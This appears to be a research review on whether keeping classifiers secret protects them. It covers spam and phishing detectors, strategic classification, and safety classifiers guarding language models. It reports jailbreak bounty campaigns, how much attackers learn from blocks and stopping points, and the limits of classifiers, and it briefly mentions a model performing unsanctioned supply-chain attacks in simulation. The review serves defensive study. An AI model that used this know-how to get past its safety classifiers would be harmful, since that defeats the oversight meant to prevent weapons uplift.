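These results don't show that secrecy always fails. The researchers chose which defences to attack, and in the image studies they usually knew the classifier's weights, which a company can keep on its own servers. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the weights to stay secret if they count as part of the key. Still, this record gives little reason to trust a defence whose designers tested it only against attackers who didn't know how it worked.

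### Attackers who mostly guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reply that few real attackers behave like these researchers. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only 20% had experimented on real machine learning systems. Most defence papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this assumption as a research method but think defences against less informed attackers also deserve study, even if critics say such defences violate Kerckhoffs's principle. Less informed attackers are common, and a company has to decide which threats are worth paying to stop.

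One of their examples is Facebook's system for stopping spam. It checks in layers whether an action is automated, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and whether its behaviour resembles that of a normal user. The last layer examines the content of the post, which most attacks in research papers target. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The first layer also stops rapid, repeated queries. The search for ignored features described above would be much harder against this system, because the attacker couldn't tell whether changing one feature had caused a rejection.

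Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice by studying a commercial phishing detector that compares the appearance of web pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate evasions. The most common tricks were changing the style of the impersonated company's name, blurring its logo and cropping the image. None of these seemed to require calculations based on the detector's internals, though the researchers say they can't be sure.

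The sample is seriously limited because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had imitated a legitimate page well enough, the detector would have confidently passed it and the analysts would never have seen it. Sethi and colleagues are worried about exactly this kind of attack. We can't conclude from the study that such attacks are rare, even though it shows that crude evasion is common.

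Secrecy did not stop more determined attackers in a contest that Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and asked them to get each one past seven detectors without changing how it looked. Contestants couldn't inspect the detectors, but each query returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, with 320, averaged fewer than five queries per evasion.

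By that count, hiding the detectors achieved almost nothing. But the winning team of two relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. The third-place contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days with nearly twice as many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts can leave out most of what an attack requires, which is time and expertise. A secret design can deter criminals who have easier targets, but this protection weakens whenever time or expertise becomes easier to obtain.

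Withholding features may add little if most attackers guess. An ordinary ensemble already produces many close votes on attacks by someone who doesn't filter their inputs, so withholding features mainly helps against someone who does. Even then, the defender benefits only if the attacker probes the model and discards every doubtful input but doesn't look at a few hundred legitimate examples. Such attackers may exist, particularly where legitimate data are private, but neither the experiments nor the evidence from real attacks shows how common they are.

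## When hiding a classifier helps the defender

Game theory can show how much secrecy helps the defender against an attacker who thinks ahead. The defender picks a classifier and decides how much to reveal about it, and the attacker picks an attack. A table lists how often each attack succeeds against each classifier.

If the defender keeps its choice secret, the two sides play a Nash game, in which each chooses without seeing the other's choice. At the solution, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender reveals its choice, they play a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds. The harm to the defender from revealing its choice is the attacker's extra success in the Stackelberg game compared with the Nash game.

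### Revealing that a model is defended

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this loss of security for image classifiers. Their defender chooses between an ordinary network and one built to resist small changes to the image. The attacker can't query that network, so they prepare altered images on a surrogate network, which can also be ordinary or resistant. The study covered nine published attacks and 181 models. The table gives the share of images that the defender's network misclassified, averaged over the attacks.

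| Data | Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attacks on defended networks worked better when the surrogate was also defended. Earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary surrogates, which made defended networks look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised a defended network's error by 4.6 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

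This seems a good reason to hide whether a network is defended, but an attacker can often guess. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, the error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who reveals which network is in use should choose the defended one. The attacker then uses the matching surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who hides the choice can do better by using the ordinary network at random 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by about a third of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the defended network did better against this attack with either surrogate, so a sensible defender would always choose it, and the attacker gains nothing from being told.

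Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that merely revealing whether a model is defended can damage its security, which is true in their games, though the damage is small.

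The benefit of hiding the classifier also depends on requiring the open defender to commit to a single network. If the defender could instead announce the odds of using each network and draw one at random for each image, the announcement wouldn't help the attacker, because both surrogates do equally well against those odds. Only the draw would have to stay secret, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows replaceable secrets like this one.

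### Choosing between classifiers at random

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out when such draws help. Their defender has two classifiers, A and B, which disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and uses A with probability p. A targeted attacker prepares an input that is certain to get past one of them. If the defender happens to draw the other, the attack still works with probability 1 − Δ. So

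success when aiming at A = 1 − Δ(1 − p)

success when aiming at B = 1 − Δp

The attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more often. The defender therefore does best by using each classifier half the time (p = 1/2), which limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2. Equal use is still best when one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

The benefit is small when both classifiers are good, because they seldom disagree. If each misclassifies 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, and the attack succeeds at least 99% of the time. If each misclassifies 20%, they could disagree on 40%, and the success rate could fall to 80%. So better classifiers do worse after a targeted attack, though Vorobeychik and Li say they aren't recommending bad ones. The calculation also covers only one attempt by the attacker. Someone who can resend the same input gets a new random choice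 of classifier each time, like the attacker who repeatedly queried Sethi and colleagues' randomised ensemble.

In an experiment on the Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam filters on separate sets of features and switched between them at random. This made the combination harder to reverse-engineer, but the advantage faded as the filters got more training examples. More training information weakened this defence because it made the two filters more alike, not because each filter leaked more information.

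Their advice for indiscriminate attacks is usually the opposite. In the simplest version of their model, such an attack spoils a share f of all inputs, whichever classifier the defender draws. If the classifiers' ordinary error rates are ε_A and ε_B, the total error is

f + (1 − f) · [p ε_A + (1 − p) ε_B]

The defender can reduce only the part in square brackets, and does so by always using the more accurate classifier. Exceptions include cases where the more accurate classifier is much easier to attack and randomising draws the attacker towards the other one. But under the model's assumptions, an attack prepared for one classifier does equal damage to the other, which removes most of the reason to switch. Attacks by Sethi and colleagues' indiscriminate attacker need not do equal damage to both.

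A defender can also randomise the threshold of a single detector. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) found that this forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost.

### When hiding a rule makes it less accurate

Unlike spammers, many people who adapt to a classifier are not its opponents. A borrower who would repay a loan may cancel a credit card to look better to the bank. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features, at a cost, to get a favourable answer. The usual model is a Stackelberg game in which the firm publishes its rule and people respond. Approval is worth 1 to each person and refusal −1, so anyone facing refusal will accept a cost of up to 2 to avoid it.

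Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard normal distribution, those with a score of at least 0 will repay, and applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 to reach what they believe is the cutoff. If the bank announces a cutoff of 2, everyone who will repay reaches it and nobody else does, so the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose the bank hides the cutoff and applicants estimate it at 1.9. The estimated and real cutoffs give different decisions for only 0.6% of unaltered scores. But every applicant who starts between 0 and 2 now ends up below the real cutoff, so the bank wrongly refuses 48% of all applicants. If applicants had instead estimated the cutoff at 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 would have given up, and the bank would have wrongly refused 4%.

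Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error with the rule hidden − error with the rule public

They simulated the bell-curve case with applicants who learned the cutoff from examples of other people's results. The loss from hiding the cutoff was about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen very few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points after around a hundred examples, even though applicants' estimates were nearly perfect by then. The simulated applicants moved exactly to their estimated cutoff. Real applicants might leave a margin, which would avoid much of the loss.

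Hiding the rule raised the error rate by less on 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper, again with simulated responses. The increase was about 9 points when applicants had few examples and still about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, the hidden rule also refused about half of the good applicants whom the public rule would have approved. One simulated borrower would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. Most of her contacts on the site had been refused, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change her features, and was refused because she did.

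Ghalme and colleagues also give an example in which the price of opacity is negative. They proved that hiding a given rule can only change results by causing some people it would have accepted to be rejected. This hurts a bank if those people would have repaid. But if everyone who adapts is malicious, as is nearly true of spam, the extra rejections are all correct. The price of opacity is therefore a reason for lenders to publish their rules, but not for designers of spam filters.

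The effect of hiding a classifier also depends on how people learn about it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that when people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, hiding the current one multiplies the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports simulations in which a hidden fixed rule lost its advantage once people had pooled about 100 results. A randomised rule stayed robust even after full disclosure, because nobody could know which classifier they would face. Disclosure can also be partial. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld let the system choose both its classifier and what to reveal about it, and they argue that full disclosure isn't always best.

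### Giving manipulable data less weight

A designer can also respond to gaming without hiding anything. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider someone who wants to estimate a person's natural behaviour, η, but sees only the behaviour x that the person displays. If the rule gives x a weight of β, people respond according to their gaming ability, γ:

x = η + mβγ

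The constant m sets how easy the behaviour is to manipulate. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could simply subtract the effect. The harm comes from differences in ability, because a high x may then indicate either the right kind of person or a skilled manipulator. When η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the best rule with weight β is

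(1 − β)² + m²β⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing the data. The second is the loss from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because a higher weight encourages more gaming and increases the effect of each act.

In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a naive designer who fits the rule to data from before anyone games it uses a weight of 1. A designer who keeps retraining on new data settles at 0.7, where the rule fits the behaviour it produces. The best weight is lower still, say 0.6. Setting m² to 0.87 roughly reproduces these weights and gives errors of 0.87, 0.30 and 0.27 respectively. At 0.6, fitting the new data would give a weight of about 0.75, but adopting that weight would bring back the gaming. The designer therefore has to commit to a weight below the one that best fits the data. A bank with many competitors may be unable to do that, since each bank gains by using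 all the information in a credit score.

### The phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a similar idea on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, as many digital lenders' apps in Kenya do, and received a new offer each week. Some offers paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The researchers used the responses to estimate what each behaviour cost to manipulate. They estimated that outgoing calls were about 17 times as costly to manipulate as outgoing texts.

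Other offers paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. The experiment compared a standard prediction rule with a robust one that accounted for the costs of manipulation. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for a call and deducted 0.11 cents for a text, plus 0.12 cents for each evening text. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting, while others saw the formula and could use sliders to work out what they would earn.

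The table shows the typical prediction error, in dollars of weekly payment, over three targets: income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing participants the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. With the formula shown, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that openness raises error by at most 8%, comparing the robust rule when shown with the standard rule when hidden. But the most accurate combination was the robust rule with its formula hidden, and showing that formula raised its error by 13%.

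Secrecy worked because people guessed the rule incorrectly. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants paid to act like high earners without seeing the formula made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts. Those who saw the formula made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the comparisons of hidden and visible rules use only 200 to 250 weekly observations per group. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the income rule was weak to begin with and gaming could not reduce its accuracy by much.

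An online appendix to a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), suggests that designers may not need a costly experiment to build a robust rule. The researchers estimated manipulation costs by asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. For income, they predicted an error of $3.88 for a disclosed standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey, and $3.59 for one based on the experiment.

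The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain when people game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how this can fail. A designer who retrained on all past data needed more than a thousand rounds to approach a stable rule. A designer who used only the latest data never reached one, because the rule kept switching between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake.

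### Leakage and manipulation

Sethi and colleagues argue for using less information because it leaks, while Frankel and Kartik do so because people can manipulate it. If the attacker already knows the whole rule, leakage no longer matters, but manipulation still does. Frankel and Kartik's model and the robust Kenyan rule both assume such an attacker, so they support using less information only where that information is easy to fake.

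The two arguments can also lead to different choices of features. A designer worried about manipulation gives little weight to features that are easy to fake and relies on those that are harder to fake, some of which a designer worried about leakage might withhold. Guarding against manipulation doesn't necessarily require a smaller model. In Kenya, the standard and robust income rules each used three features, but the features and their weights differed.

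The Kenyan results show that secrecy can protect a rule, which is one premise of the leakage argument. But the researchers gave participants the formula, so the experiment measures how much knowing it helped them and provides little evidence about how easily they could have learned it by probing. To test whether a smaller model leaks less, researchers would have to let people probe rules of different sizes and compare how well they learned to game each one.

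## Safety classifiers for language models

Companies already pay people to probe the classifiers that guard large language models. A capable model may be able to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for such help, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Several companies therefore use separate classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers. Anyone with an account can send a request, see whether the system blocks it, and rephrase it.

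### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The designers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The chemical weapons version permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on every topic. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The designers add a pool of harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than live traffic, so ordinary users cannot poison it.

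One classifier reads the request and another reads the answer as the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The second classifier has to decide before it has seen the whole answer, and it can't withdraw text that the user has already read. By the end of training, its score after t tokens is the highest it has given so far:

score(t) = max { σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ) }

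Here z is the classifier's raw output at each token, and σ converts it into a probability. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops generating the answer.

### Attack success, refusals and cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none matched the full detail on more than five.

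The researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each part of the defence contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. An improved version refused only 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did better on the same prompts, but the participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype.

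Another version, limited to chemical weapons, was closer to being deployable. On a collection of jailbreaks that included techniques absent from training, the classifiers cut attack success from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more in chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% of conversations that the model would otherwise have answered. On a set of very hard chemistry questions, the false alarm rate was 26%.

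### More examples and more kinds of example

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on different fractions of the synthetic data and held them to the same limits on false alarms. Those trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. In another experiment, they used a quarter of the data and varied the number of ways they transformed it. More transformations generally helped, so variety has some value apart from the number of examples.

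Adding synthetic harmless examples of permitted topics to the training data improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers without them were still trained on the pool of ordinary conversations. This is probably because a classifier that can distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry raises fewer false alarms, so its designers can set a stricter threshold.

Some additions made the classifiers worse. Automatically generated attacks had helped the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the chemical weapons version because many of the accompanying, supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics. Classifiers also did worse when built from a model that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this earlier training had taught a different idea of harm. Both problems involve mislabelled or conflicting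 information, which would reduce accuracy even if no attacker probed the system.

These comparisons tested every classifier on the same fixed collection of attacks, and the attackers did not adapt. The results therefore show that more data helps a classifier recognise existing jailbreaks, but not how much longer it would take someone to find a new one.

### Letting the classifier see the whole exchange

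An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question that produced it. A classifier that reads only answers will miss this, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both together. They then paid people to attack four systems. They counted an attack method as a serious find if it answered more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

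| System | Serious finds | Queries by attackers | Relative computing cost | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Seeing the whole exchange roughly halved the rate of serious finds per query, and refusals also fell by about half. This is the most direct comparison of classifiers with more and less information while real people try to beat both. But there were few finds. If the first two systems were equally weak and every query had the same chance of success, a split this favourable to the second would still happen about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 finds in 993,000 queries, a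 result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. However, the later systems also used newer underlying models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards along the way. Even the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra information, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the old system did.

No participant found a method that got the last two systems to answer all eight questions. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2026 that expert testers have broken even the best-defended systems.

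The probe in the last system is closer to the features of a spam filter. While Claude writes an answer, its network produces thousands of internal values, called activations, for every token. The probe adds these up with learned weights:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W the weights and b a constant. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then averages the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra computing at about 1%.

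Cunningham and colleagues varied how many of the network's layers the probe could read. About 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attack exchanges succeeded when it read every layer, and it always did worse with fewer. This supports the usual advice to use more features, but the attacks again didn't adapt. Adding training examples helped less than adding layers, because the probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the data.

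The probe and the larger classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, although all were trained on data from the same source. Anthropic used both to block, and the combination stopped more of the recorded attacks than either did alone. Sethi and colleagues' work suggests that a designer could instead leave one of the two out of the blocking decision and treat disagreement between them as an alarm. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement on these systems.

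### Larger models and adversarial training

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of size more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and attacked each one with automated searches that started afresh.

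Model size alone didn't reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that, among models that answer questions, larger ones took more resources to attack but weren't consistently harder to jailbreak.

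Adversarial training was far more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mix of attacked and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round required more computation.

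One part of this study comes close to the experiment needed to settle the dispute over training information. The researchers trained classifiers against an attack that can inspect the model's internals, then tested them against a second attack that chooses its changes using only the scores the classifier returns. The second attack tried about 1,200 candidate texts per message, so the number of attempts stayed about the same while the classifier trained on more and more examples of attacks. Attack success kept falling, with no sign of levelling off. Any help the extra information gave this attacker was therefore too small to outweigh the benefit to the classifier. However, the experiment did not test the effect of withholding features, because the classifiers all read the same text.

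The protection had limits. Training against a weak, random attack did little to help the larger models resist a strong one. Training also failed to protect any model reliably when the attack text came at the beginning of the message instead of the end.

Howe and colleagues then compared what each side has to spend. For a fixed rate of successful attacks, their results roughly follow

attacker's computing ∝ (defender's computing)ᵏ

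with k below 1 for every model size they studied. If k were 0.5, for example, four times as much adversarial training would only double the cost of an attack. But the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, a large enough model would eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from models much smaller than today's largest, and it assumes an attacker who can run the search without anyone noticing.

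### Retraining after a few observed attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defender can recover after seeing one successful example of each of several jailbreaking strategies. They placed Llama Guard 2, a safeguard model whose weights Meta has published, in front of three language models. Another language model generated up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the defender retrained the guard on these and on ordinary requests.

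Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions that the defender hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

The variations account for much of this. Averaged over both kinds of test, 12% of attacks still succeeded after retraining without variations, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. When the researchers used fewer variations, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from variety and not simply from longer training. The language model that wrote the variations added information that the observed attacks didn't contain.

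These results weaken one of Sethi and colleagues' arguments for withholding information. The defender could recover without holding any new features in reserve, as in Sethi and Kantardzic's streaming test.

But the jailbreak test made the defender's job easier in ways that Sethi and colleagues would object to. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the step that withheld features are meant to help with. They also didn't adapt their modified attacks to the retrained guard. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it, and that rapid retraining may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious harm.

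Companies use the same approach. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, Anthropic released a version with a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### What attackers can learn from being blocked

More attempts do produce more success. Howe and colleagues found that it rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computing, both with and without adversarial training. But attackers can improve their chances merely by trying more often, and this alone doesn't mean that the classifier is teaching them anything. Suppose every query has the same chance r of producing a serious find. Then after Q queries

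P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − r)^Q

At the average rates in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, someone who sent 20,000 queries would have about a 31% chance of getting past the separate classifiers and a 10% chance of getting past the final system. An attacker who learned from each refusal would have a lower chance than these rates imply at first and a higher chance later. The published results give only totals and the hours spent on successful methods, which isn't enough to tell how much of the attackers' success came from learning.

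A classifier that stops an answer partway also reveals more than one bit, because the user can see where it stopped. Answers in Sharma and colleagues' traffic sample averaged about 600 tokens. With 600 possible stopping points, plus the case where the answer isn't stopped, a single exchange could reveal up to about nine bits. The real figure would be lower because most stopping points are far less likely than others.

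Developers publish some details of their classifiers and withhold others. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details "to preserve system security", but they published an example constitution and described the architecture to the people attacking the system. They also told those people which of their submitted answers had passed the 50% mark, which real users would not learn. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published a long list of cybersecurity tasks in four groups, from prohibited to benign, and said how it intends to treat each. The list doesn't include the weights or thresholds. This division mostly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, if the weights count as part of the key.

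Secrecy still plays some part. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity gives lower scores to jailbreaks that take months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The company also monitors conversations offline, after the model has answered. This monitoring is the closest these systems come to Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden detection model, because users get no immediate feedback from it. Its designers can use everything they know without weakening the blocking classifier.

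Published weights remove much of this protection. Anyone can copy a safeguard model such as Llama Guard 2 and query it offline without limit. That should make it easier to beat than a similar closed model, but researchers don't appear to have published a direct comparison. A fair comparison would be hard, since the leading closed systems also have more computing power, more paid testing and several other layers of defence. An open safeguard that a company has privately retrained, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment, falls somewhere in between, since an attacker could use the public version as a surrogate.

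On balance, the evidence from language models favours giving the classifier more information. Training on more varied examples, classifying the whole exchange, using more of the model's activations and doing more adversarial training were all associated with fewer successful attacks, and several were also associated with fewer false refusals or no increase in them. No published experiment seems to have varied the information given to a safety classifier while allowing attackers the same number of queries against each version. Nor has anyone measured whether jailbreaks that beat a classifier with more information are harder to detect afterwards, as Sethi and colleagues predicted.

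### Tests of deployed systems in 2026

In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from AISI's red team, attributes the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and not to more capable models. On one model, requests for help with biological misuse took about five hours to get through, while other kinds of harmful request took much less. The model's general ability can't explain this difference, since both results came from the same model.

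In Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the attacker's success rate was 5.4%, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular tasks.

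Some of that improvement comes from strictness. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The attacker had the same number of turns in both tests, but the false alarm rates presumably differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a better-informed classifier. A wide margin is easier to tolerate because a false alarm doesn't always end in a refusal. According to the model's system card, a blocked cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Later updates recovered some of the lost accuracy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the biology classifier now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity too, and no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

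*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared companies' models under identical conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Such a wide gap between models of the same generation suggests that security depends more on how much each company invests in safeguards than on what is technically possible.

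There is less independent evidence on the newest systems. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But the testers turned off the model's cybersecurity classifiers to see what it would attempt without them, so the results don't show how much those classifiers would have stopped.
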